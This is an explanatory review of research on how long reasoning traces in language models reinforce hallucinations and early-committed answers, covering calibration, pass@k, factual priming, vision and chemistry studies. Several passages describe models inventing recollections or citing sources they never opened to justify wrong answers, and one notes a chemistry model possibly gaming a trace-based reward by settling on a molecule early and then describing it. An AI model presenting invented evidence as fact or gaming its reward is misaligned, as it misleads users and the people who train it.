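# Hallucination and bias reinforced by long chain-of-thought reasoning in large language models

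## How reasoning models work and how their errors are measured

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace ("trace" for short). Long traces have brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a model can work through a problem and sometimes correct its own mistakes. Results are more mixed on questions of fact and judgement. The model can make a mistake early in a trace, repeat it, invent support for it, and then give a wrong answer with more confidence than it had at the start.

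Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) give a clear example in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They asked gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, in what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, a learned society for AI research. The model had no search tool, and the prompt told it to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". At low reasoning effort, it produced a few lines that considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 and described the answer as uncertain, then declined to answer.

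At high effort, the trace was around a thousand words long. It began much like the short one, with 2008, 2004 and 2008 again, each followed by a question mark, and then "maybe in 2005". The model soon wrote a full sentence in quotation marks announcing Mylopoulos's 2005 fellowship, and presented it as something it recalled reading. It also mentioned a CV that "maybe lists" the award and, later, a list on the AAAI website, though it had opened neither. By the end it wrote that it was "fairly sure it's 2005", and it answered 2005. The reference answer is 1993. Early in the trace, the model had also written that the AAAI began naming Fellows in 2001, which cannot be true if Mylopoulos became one in 1993, and which ruled out the correct year for the rest of the trace.

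Zhao and colleagues chose this pair from a comparison of 14 models to illustrate the failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. They also ran gpt-oss-20b with some randomness, which means a second run at either setting might have gone differently.

### Why a model's own sentences act as evidence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network takes in everything so far (the instructions, the question, its own output) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. For a question *x*, a trace *r* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the probability of the answer is

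P(*y* | *x*, *r*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*, *r*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *r*, *y*₁) × …

The model conditions its output on the reasoning trace as well as the question, so what it has written about Mylopoulos affects the output along with what the user wrote about him.

Many models learn by predicting each word of a large body of text from the words before it, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes. In such text, when a sentence says someone is on the 2005 list, the sentences after it usually agree. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to continue in agreement with the sentence, whether it came from someone who had checked the list or from the model's own random draw.

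Sampling a token also discards information. Suppose that, just before writing a year, the model gave 2005 a probability of 20% and 2008 a probability of 18%. Once it writes "2005", the text no longer shows that 2008 was almost as likely. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) describes sampling as collapsing a spread of candidates into one token that every later step inherits. In long factual answers from the Qwen3 family of open models, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to lack support when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. The ratio rose with model size, although the larger models fabricated less overall. Chakrabarti kept only answers that contained both kinds of claim, which removes some of the difference between easy and obscure topics. Some of that difference remains, because an obscure part of a biography can leave two neighbouring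 claims unsupported without the first causing the second.

Experiments that edit the earlier text avoid this problem. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied the share of correct answers in a model's previous output and found that later correctness depended strongly on it. Accuracy also fell as the text grew, even when that share was held fixed. On confidence, *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models that had seen answers earlier in the conversation concentrated their probabilities on fewer options, whether those answers were right or wrong.

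A model can still correct an earlier mistake, and once its trace contains a sound correction, it conditions later text on that correction too. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave the effect its usual name, hallucination snowballing. They also found that ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that earlier errors led to more errors over long runs of simple steps. Using larger models did not solve the problem, but letting a model reason before each step reduced it.

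### From prompts to trained reasoning

Chain-of-thought reasoning began in 2022 as a prompting technique. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard forms, in which the user either shows the model a few worked examples or adds "Let's think step by step". OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) were trained to produce a reasoning trace without being asked. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, which starts with fine-tuning on examples and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training strengthens those that earn a reward. For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a simple program that checks the final result. The network has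 the same basic structure as an ordinary chat model, so everything above about token-by-token generation still applies.

Users and researchers can vary the reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning they request or allow. OpenAI's models accept an effort level (low, medium or high). Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accept a number of tokens; Zhao and colleagues used settings from 256 to 4,096. For open models that offer neither control, researchers often change the generated text directly. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) called their version budget forcing. They shortened the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, and lengthened it by suppressing that marker whenever the model produced it and appending the word "Wait".

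In the paper's own example, the model, asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry", counted two and tried to stop. When "Wait" replaced the end marker, it reread the question, counted again and got three. Forcing the model to continue raised its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The gains then levelled off, and suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

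Later work has been more critical of the method. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such experiments to the lower scores of traces that were cut short. The s1 model improved at the fourth "Wait" and got worse at the fifth. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a small Qwen model trained under a fixed token limit spent more tokens after "Wait" without regaining the benefit that longer reasoning normally brings. Results obtained with "Wait" may also not carry over to effort levels, because "Wait" prompts the model to review what it has just written, whereas the model has learned to follow an effort level from the start of its trace.

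### What counts as an error

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. It can occur in the trace, the final answer or both. The high-effort run on Mylopoulos has a false history of the AAAI fellowship in its trace and a false year in its answer. In the low-effort run, the model considered several wrong years in its trace, but its answer contains no hallucination because it abstained. Most tests of factual knowledge grade only the answer, so a model that answers correctly loses no marks even if its trace is full of invented details.

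Zhao and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Abstentions don't count as wrong, so a model's accuracy can improve while its hallucination rate rises. For example, a model might answer 20 out of 100 questions correctly, answer 10 wrongly and abstain on 70. If a larger budget leads it to attempt those 70 and it gets 5 of them right, its accuracy rises from 20% to 25%, but its hallucination rate rises from 10% to 75%.

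"Bias" has two meanings in this literature. One is a systematic error of judgement, such as confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, recalling or interpreting information in favour of what one already believes. The other is social stereotyping, in which a model treats people differently according to sex, ethnicity or other group membership. Wang and colleagues class this second kind under fairness rather than truthfulness. It needs its own tests because a model can be accurate about dates and still stereotype people. When researchers apply the term "confirmation bias" to a model, they are describing a pattern in its text, which may or may not come from anything like human motivation.

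### Confidence and calibration

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways, which can disagree about the same answer.

Stated confidence is how confident a model says it is when asked. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) had models, including gpt-oss-20b, give a numerical confidence rating with each answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead used ten verbal grades, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

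Answer-token likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, given everything before them. Measuring it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which commercial services may not provide. It is also less informative in a reasoning model. After a trace that has already concluded "answer: 2005", the token "2005" is very easy to predict, so its probability mostly reflects whether the answer matches the trace and is weak evidence of whether the answer is correct. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this problem implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*.

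Measuring agreement requires running the model several times on the same question. If seven of ten runs give the answer 2005, agreement is 0.7. Because the model writes a new trace in each run, low agreement can reveal a guess that looks certain in any single trace, though this measure can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Any of these numbers is useful only if it tracks the truth. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. To measure departures from this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

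ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a model gives only ten answers, all at 90% confidence, and six are right, its error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and it is overconfident.

The vertical bars in the formula discard the sign, so the error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out. Suppose we add ten more answers at 60% confidence, nine of them right. That bin is also off by 0.3, in the other direction, so the total stays at 0.3 even though average confidence and overall accuracy are now both exactly 75%. Even a model with zero error can give confidence scores that don't help a user pick out the wrong answers.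 This happens if the model is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% to every answer. Discrimination measures that kind of help. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Del and colleagues use it because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement over a handful of samples can take only a few values, so neither works well as a literal probability.

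### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Does more reasoning help?" can mean at least three things. A study may turn reasoning on and off, keep it on and vary the reasoning budget for the same questions, or change nothing and check whether the model's longer traces end in more errors across a whole set of questions.

Turning on reasoning and increasing its budget can have opposite effects on the same model's hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Zhao and colleagues found that moving GPT-5 from almost no reasoning to low effort raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% and cut its hallucination rate from 24.5% to 14.9%. Raising the effort further increased the hallucination rate by about nine percentage points. Reporting only one of these steps can therefore give a misleading picture of how reasoning affects hallucination.

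Comparing long and short traces across different questions is the least reliable guide of the three, because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), Qwen3-8B's wrong answers came with longer traces than its right ones, but trace length also rose with the difficulty of the problem. Some invented figures show how far this can mislead:

| | Shorter traces | Longer traces |
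|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 500 tokens, 90% right | 1,000 tokens, 95% right |
| Hard question | 4,000 tokens, 10% right | 8,000 tokens, 20% right |

Longer traces are correct more often on each question. But when the two questions are pooled, with equal numbers of traces in each cell, traces of 1,000 tokens or fewer are correct 92.5% of the time, compared with 15% for traces of 4,000 tokens or more.

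Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the times people took on visual puzzles and found such a reversal. On any one puzzle, successful attempts took longer than failed ones (a slope of +0.24 on a logarithmic scale). Across puzzles, longer times went with less success (−0.54), because people solved the easy puzzles quickly. When all attempts were pooled, successful and failed ones took about the same time.

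Comparing several traces for the same question helps separate the effect of trace length from that of question difficulty. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) generated 16 traces per question with each of ten models and subtracted each question's average before testing whether length correlated with correctness. Shorter traces were still more often right in most of the models, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole association. The link was most consistent on the harder mathematics problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports the association more narrowly, on questions a model solves only some of the time. Accuracy on these questions peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct trace, while length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions.

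Even this leaves the direction of causation unclear. A model may go wrong because it writes too much, or it may write a lot because it has already gone wrong and keeps trying. Varying the reasoning budget on the same question is a better test, because the experimenter sets the amount of reasoning rather than leaving it to depend on how much difficulty the model has. Results at very low budgets still need careful interpretation. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only 256 tokens, the model sometimes abstained because the limit had cut off its reasoning.

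## Facts recalled during reasoning, true and invented

A model must answer a closed-book question from what it learned in training, without search or documents, so every fact in its reasoning trace comes from the same network that will produce the answer. Once the model has written a fact down, though, that fact works as a premise. A false premise can rule out the right answer, as in the Mylopoulos example, and a true one can make it easier to reach.

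### Switching reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, measured how much reasoning helps recall by comparing the same models with reasoning on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B can each run either way, so a model's stored knowledge is identical in both conditions. The questions came from two sets of 1,000. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected subset of SimpleQA. EntityQuestions fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?", and the study used only its questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and music labels, where a lucky guess is unlikely. Few of the questions call for reasoning in the ordinary sense; in SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of the 1,000 need only a single fact.

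For each question they sampled up to 100 answers in each mode and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* out of *n* samples are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* items from *n*. Suppose a model gets a question right in 2 samples out of 100. Its pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 2%. Its pass@10 is about 19%, and its pass@100 is 100%. At large *k*, the measure shows whether a model can produce the right answer at all, however rarely.

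Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. The most striking gain was on SimpleQA-Verified, where Qwen3-32B's score nearly doubled. Questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning gained no more than the simple ones. There were too few of them for a precise comparison, but breaking questions into steps seems unlikely to have produced most of the improvement. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding a "think step-by-step" cue improved models' factual recall but not their mathematics, another sign that recall and step-by-step problem solving behave differently.

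### Extra computation

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it answers, whatever the words in the trace mean. To test this effect alone, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the original length, before the model answered. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the sentence only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole gain.

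One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on, although its trace had only restated the question and planned a search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the repeated filler, but gave a wrong answer with a single "Let me think."

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The filler contained no factual claims, so invented facts can't explain the decline. Very long traces may do some harm regardless of what they assert, although a model wouldn't normally repeat one sentence for thousands of tokens.

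Gekhman and colleagues found that filler never fully matched ordinary reasoning when they considered all values of *k*. It came close on a single attempt, judging by a later analysis in which ordinary reasoning averaged 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, with a few questions left out.

Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, improved several open models' performance on short problems, including some that combined recall with arithmetic. They could also read the recalled facts from the network's internal state while it processed the dots. *Think Fast* (2026) reports practically no effect from filler in newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4, when results are pooled across benchmarks. The benefit may depend on the task, the model or both.

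### Priming by related facts

Gemini's real traces on these questions listed candidate answers, described searches and mentioned related facts, but rarely contained logical derivations. In people, thinking about one concept makes neighbouring concepts easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that related facts help a model in a similar way, and called the effect factual priming.

To test the idea, they used a language model to extract the facts from each trace, then removed those that repeated the question or gave away either the correct answer or the model's chosen answer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts, either in place of its trace or in the prompt with reasoning off. Both versions clearly beat meaningless text of similar length, and the list of facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning. On EntityQuestions, using the list in place of the trace worked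 as well as full reasoning, with far less text.

In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked a model to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the statement naming the tenth king, switched reasoning off and gave the model the other facts from its list. It answered correctly again. When they gave it filler of the same length instead of the facts, it named the seventh king.

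The lists could still have leaked some answers, because the filter left in facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. Removing every mention of the answer reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still helped considerably more than filler did.

### When a recalled fact is false

The facts a model recalls to prime itself may be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, check whether each extracted fact was correct. A manual check of 20 verdicts found no mistakes. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded traces with no facts or with facts that the checker couldn't confirm or refute.

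On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a later summary of the work, calls this the "hallucination trap".

Question difficulty could produce this gap on its own, since obscure topics lead to both invented details and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those whose traces were all correct or all wrong. For each remaining question, they plotted the share of correct answers among hallucinated traces against the share among clean traces. If invented facts made no difference and the shares contained no random error, the points would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The fitted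 slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

This suggests a real effect, but a much smaller one than the pooled figures suggest, and chance may account for part of it. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from ten traces has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Random error in the clean-trace figures flattens the fitted line, so the slope would fall somewhat below 1 even if invented facts did no harm. The comparison also can't establish which error came first, since a model that has already reached a wrong answer may invent facts to fit it. In addition, a trace that states more facts has more chances to include a false one.

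Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy would improve if a system kept only some of the traces:

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Traces that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On SimpleQA-Verified, most of the gain comes from choosing traces that state facts, whether or not those facts are correct. Requiring them to be correct adds 1.1 percentage points. Hallucinated traces are probably the majority of traces that state facts, because the average for the whole group is 30.2%, much closer to the 26.4% for hallucinated traces than to the 41.4% for clean ones. If invented facts caused the whole 15-point gap between hallucinated and clean traces, removing the hallucinated ones should have added far more than 1.1 points. Question difficulty therefore probably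 explains most of the gap.

Selecting traces is of limited practical use, because a system that can search the web to check the facts in a trace could often look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using these checks in training, to reward models for intermediate steps that the evidence supports.

### Facts that models can reach only by reasoning

At large *k*, pass@k can count a question as solved when only one answer in 100 is correct. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers to each question, and tried to separate facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but couldn't retrieve.

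To test whether a model has encoded a fact, Calderon and colleagues give it the beginning of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the fact. One passage describes how three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A second version ends with a direct question instead. They count the fact as encoded if the model, with reasoning off, succeeds more than half the time on either version.

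They then removed the article and asked four short questions, two in each direction, such as who the bassist was and which band Paterson formed with the three others. They count a model as knowing the fact only if it is right more than half the time on all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% with reasoning off and 11–12% with it on. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall without it, and fewer than 20% of the facts that the model had not encoded. This supports the idea that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored. The strongest models in the study could access 10–20% of all the facts only through reasoning.

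Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-visited. GPT-5 gained 19 points on questions that reversed the article's order and 12 on questions that followed it.

Calderon and colleagues note that models with reasoning on also failed to recall some facts they had recalled with it off. In the Gemma 3 family, which was not specifically trained to reason, a chain-of-thought prompt made models more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts but less likely to do so every time or nearly every time. Reasoning improved both measures in the models trained for it. Reasoning training may explain the difference, but the model families also differ in size and data.

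### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k gives full credit for one correct answer among many samples and doesn't penalize the wrong ones. Consider a model that, with reasoning off, answers a question with "I don't know" all 100 times. Its pass@100 and hallucination rate on that question are both zero. If reasoning leads it to give 99 wrong answers and one right one, its pass@100 rises to 100%, but its hallucination rate rises to 99%, so a user who asks once will almost certainly get a false answer.

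A high pass@k can also reflect luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that the score approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows, if the model has any chance of producing the correct answer. A model that guessed at random among 50 plausible years would be right 2% of the time but would have an 87% chance of guessing the right year at least once in 100 attempts.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of the gains from reasoning. Accuracy on single attempts also improved, the EntityQuestions categories are hard to guess, and Calderon and colleagues required models to be right more than half the time. However, their score divides correct answers by the total of correct and incorrect ones, so it leaves out replies that decline to answer. Such replies were rare in their tests, but leaving them out means that neither study can show whether reasoning leads a model to guess when it would otherwise have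 abstained. Better recall is therefore compatible with the higher hallucination rates that Zhao and colleagues found at larger reasoning budgets.

### When the evidence is in a picture

Even when a model can check its answer against an image, longer reasoning can lead it to invent details, because it may rely more on its own text and less on the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, which did not have the extra reasoning training. The reasoning models hallucinated more across five tests of visual perception, at both model sizes tested. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

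Liu and colleagues then examined attention, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. The reasoning models put less weight on image tokens and more on the written instructions, and this shift grew as the traces became longer. The shift is consistent with the models relying on word associations instead of the image, but it may have accompanied the errors without causing them.

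They also varied trace length directly, using token limits, added "Wait"s, and a technique that adjusts the network's internal state in the direction that separates long traces from short ones. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as traces grew longer, and it tended to peak earlier on perception tasks than on mathematics. Removing all the content of the trace lowered scores on both, so these models did best with short or moderate traces rather than none.

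Because the two kinds of task peak at different lengths, a single test setting can make a model look better or worse than it is. Liu and colleagues proposed a measure called RH-AUC, which combines accuracy on reasoning tasks (*R*) and perception tasks (*H*) at several trace lengths. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 and sorting the results by *R*, they calculate the area under the curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (*R*ᵢ₊₁ − *R*ᵢ) × (*H*ᵢ₊₁ + *H*ᵢ) ÷ 2

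A high value means that a model keeps its accuracy on images as its reasoning improves. On RH-Bench, Liu and colleagues' set of 1,000 questions divided equally between the two kinds of task, nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63. The best, Ocean-R1-7B, produced the shortest traces, but its developers had also trained it on perception in a separate stage, so it is unclear which of the two helped. Models trained on more data did not consistently score higher. MM-R1-7B scored 0.57 after training on only 6,000 mathematics examples, while R1-OneVision-7B scored 0.46 with more than 150,000 examples. All these models share the Qwen2.5-VL design, and Liu and colleagues did not retrain any of them to test these explanations.

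### Invented claims in chemistry

Chemistry allows a stricter check of the claims in a reasoning trace, because software can compare a claim about a molecule with the molecule's structure. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) checked four open reasoning models this way on twelve kinds of task. They examined claims about functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms such as a carboxylic acid. They counted a claim as invented if the group did not appear in the question, the model's answer or the reference answer, where there was one.

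When the model Chem-R converted written descriptions into molecules, 35% of its reasoning traces contained at least one invented fact. Among traces that ended in exactly the right molecule, the figure was about 31%, and the correlation between invented facts and correctness was close to zero. This contrasts with Gekhman and colleagues' results on factual questions.

Part of the contrast comes from the definition of an invented claim, which excludes any claim that matches the model's own answer, even if the answer is wrong. If Chem-R wrongly writes that a molecule contains an amide and then produces a molecule with an amide, the claim doesn't count as invented. The check therefore misses some of the false claims most likely to accompany wrong answers.

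The questions also differ in how much information they supply. A chemistry question describes the molecule, so the model can use that description and ignore a false statement in its trace. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing correct functional groups with wrong ones, either in the trace or in the question. Of 669 answers that Chem-R had got right, 5.1% became wrong when the error was in the trace and 41.3% when it was in the question. A closed-book question has no such description, which may be why false facts in the trace matter more there.

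Other parts of the chemical trace had more influence on the answer. Chem-R often drafts pieces of a molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structures as text. In traces with such a draft, substituting a wrong structure made 11.4% of the correct answers wrong, twice the 5.7% for changes to the named groups. The model was using its trace to work out answers, even though the explanations in it were unreliable.

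Li and colleagues then continued Chem-R's training with a reward that depended on the trace as well as the answer:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer (only if the trace has no detected invention) + 0.4 × (1 − hallucination score ÷ 100) + 0.2 × grounded claims

The last term rewards the model for naming up to five functional groups that the software can verify, which discourages it from avoiding inventions by making no claims. Earlier training that rewarded only the answer had barely changed the share of invented claims, which went from 22.1% to 22.6%. The new training reduced it to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of performance.

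The traces stayed about as long as before. Across the original models, more reasoning had generally come with more invented facts, so this is evidence that length alone is not the cause. A model can write a long trace with few false claims if its training encourages that.

The result comes from a single training run on one model, and the same software supplied both the reward and the final score. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect wording that the software doesn't recognise as a claim. The trained model wrote its complete answer inside the trace in 22% of responses, up from 14% before training. Since claims that match the model's answer count as supported, Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to choose a molecule early and then describe it.

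## Settling on an answer early and justifying it

Li and colleagues suspected that their chemistry model chose its answer first and then wrote a reasoning trace to fit it. A model that does this is unlikely to catch a wrong first answer. Researchers have looked for this behavior by comparing answers before and after reasoning, interrupting traces partway through, and altering the network's internal state.

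### How a first answer shapes the reasoning

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages. The model first goes from the question (*Q*) to the reasoning (*R*), and then from both of these to an answer (*A*):

P(*A*, *R* | *Q*) = P(*R* | *Q*) × P(*A* | *Q*, *R*)

An initial belief could lead the model to write one-sided reasoning or to disregard sound reasoning when it picks an answer.

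Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so Wan and colleagues used the probabilities it assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question when it answers without reasoning. They measured the strength of the belief by entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

*H* = −(1 ÷ log *n*) × Σ P(*A*ᵢ | *Q*) log P(*A*ᵢ | *Q*)

where *n* is the number of options. With five options, a probability of 20% on each gives an entropy of 1, while 96% on one option and 1% on each of the others gives about 0.14. Low entropy means a strong belief, whether or not it is correct.

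The three models they tested, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, are small chat models that reason step by step when prompted, not reasoning models. The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. The researchers had four stronger models read each trace and took a majority vote on which answer option it supported.

When Mistral-7B strongly favored one answer before reasoning, it wrote shorter traces. It spent more of each trace explaining the option it ended up supporting and gave fewer reasons against the others. That option was also more likely to be the one it would have chosen without reasoning. On questions where it started out confidently wrong, it tended to stay wrong. Its final answers to these questions still usually matched the traces, so most of the errors arose during the reasoning.

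Belief also affected the second stage, where the quality of a trace had less influence on the answer when the model already had a strong belief. Wan and colleagues then gave each model traces written by another model, which the receiving model's belief can't have shaped. They used only questions on which the trace supported a different option from the receiving model's first choice. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral-7B's reasoning 50% of the time when its own belief was strong and 77.6% when it was weak. With the roles reversed, the figures were 51% and 83.3%.

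These results don't show that the models reasoned badly, because a person who knows an answer also explains it briefly and gives little weight to an argument against it. The pattern is a bias only if a belief has more influence than its accuracy warrants, which Wan and colleagues did not measure. Many of their correlations also use averages over groups of similar questions, which reduces noise and makes the relationships look stronger than they would for single questions. Because the correlations compare different questions, they can't show whether a belief moves further in the direction it already leans. Testing that requires regressing the change in belief on the starting belief.

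Wan and colleagues also used initial beliefs to explain why reasoning helps more on some tasks than on others. They ranked six sets of questions by how much room each leaves for confirmation bias, from everyday common sense to algebra. Mistral-7B's results roughly matched the ranking. Reasoning lowered its accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and raised it by 12.6 on the algebra questions. OLMo2-7B's results did not match, because it gained 14.3 points on CommonsenseQA, which they had ranked most vulnerable to the bias, and only 2.6 on a set of logic questions that supplied the relevant facts. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to OLMo2-7B's weaker initial beliefs, which may be right but makes the ranking difficult to refute.

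### Finding the point at which a model settles

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut each reasoning trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point, they prompted the model several times to answer immediately and recorded the share of answers that matched the one it gave after the full trace. If that share starts at 12% and climbs to 99%, the reasoning has probably contributed to the answer. If it is close to 100% from the start, the model has settled on its answer before reasoning, which they call premature confidence.

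To classify the traces, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between a checkpoint's position and the agreement at that point. A value of 1 means agreement rises at every step, and a value near 0 means it has no overall trend. They labelled traces below 0.4 as premature and the rest as gradual. The correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a rise from 95% to 100% can score as highly as a rise from 5% to 100%. A second measure that accounts for the size of the rise gave the same label to more than 87% of traces.

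The traces came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. Gai and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to break each trace into single statements and check them against the question and the earlier statements. The flaws they checked for were misread questions, ignored evidence, unsupported claims, contradictions, and final answers that conflicted with the reasoning. They used four benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, GPQA (graduate-level science), LSAT (logic questions from the US law school admission test) and MuSR (puzzles based on long stories).

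| | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, gradual | Traces with a flaw, premature | Traces with a flaw, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

The difference in flaws per trace is substantial on CommonsenseQA and LSAT and small on the other two datasets. It also depends on the threshold that separates premature from gradual cases. When the threshold is 0.8 instead of 0.4, the figures on CommonsenseQA are 0.24 and 0.19. On MuSR, the order reverses at some thresholds.

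Wrong answers usually come with flawed reasoning, which could produce this result even if committing early had no separate effect. Gai and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with correct answers only. At the standard threshold, 10% of premature traces and 4.8% of gradual ones contained a flaw on CommonsenseQA, compared with 71.4% and 56.8% on GPQA. They highlight a larger gap on CommonsenseQA, 12.5% against 3.7%, but it comes from a threshold of 0.5, which gave the widest gap of the nine they tried. Some association remains, but at the standard threshold the CommonsenseQA gap shrinks from about 24 percentage points to about 5, so wrong answers account for much of the original gap.

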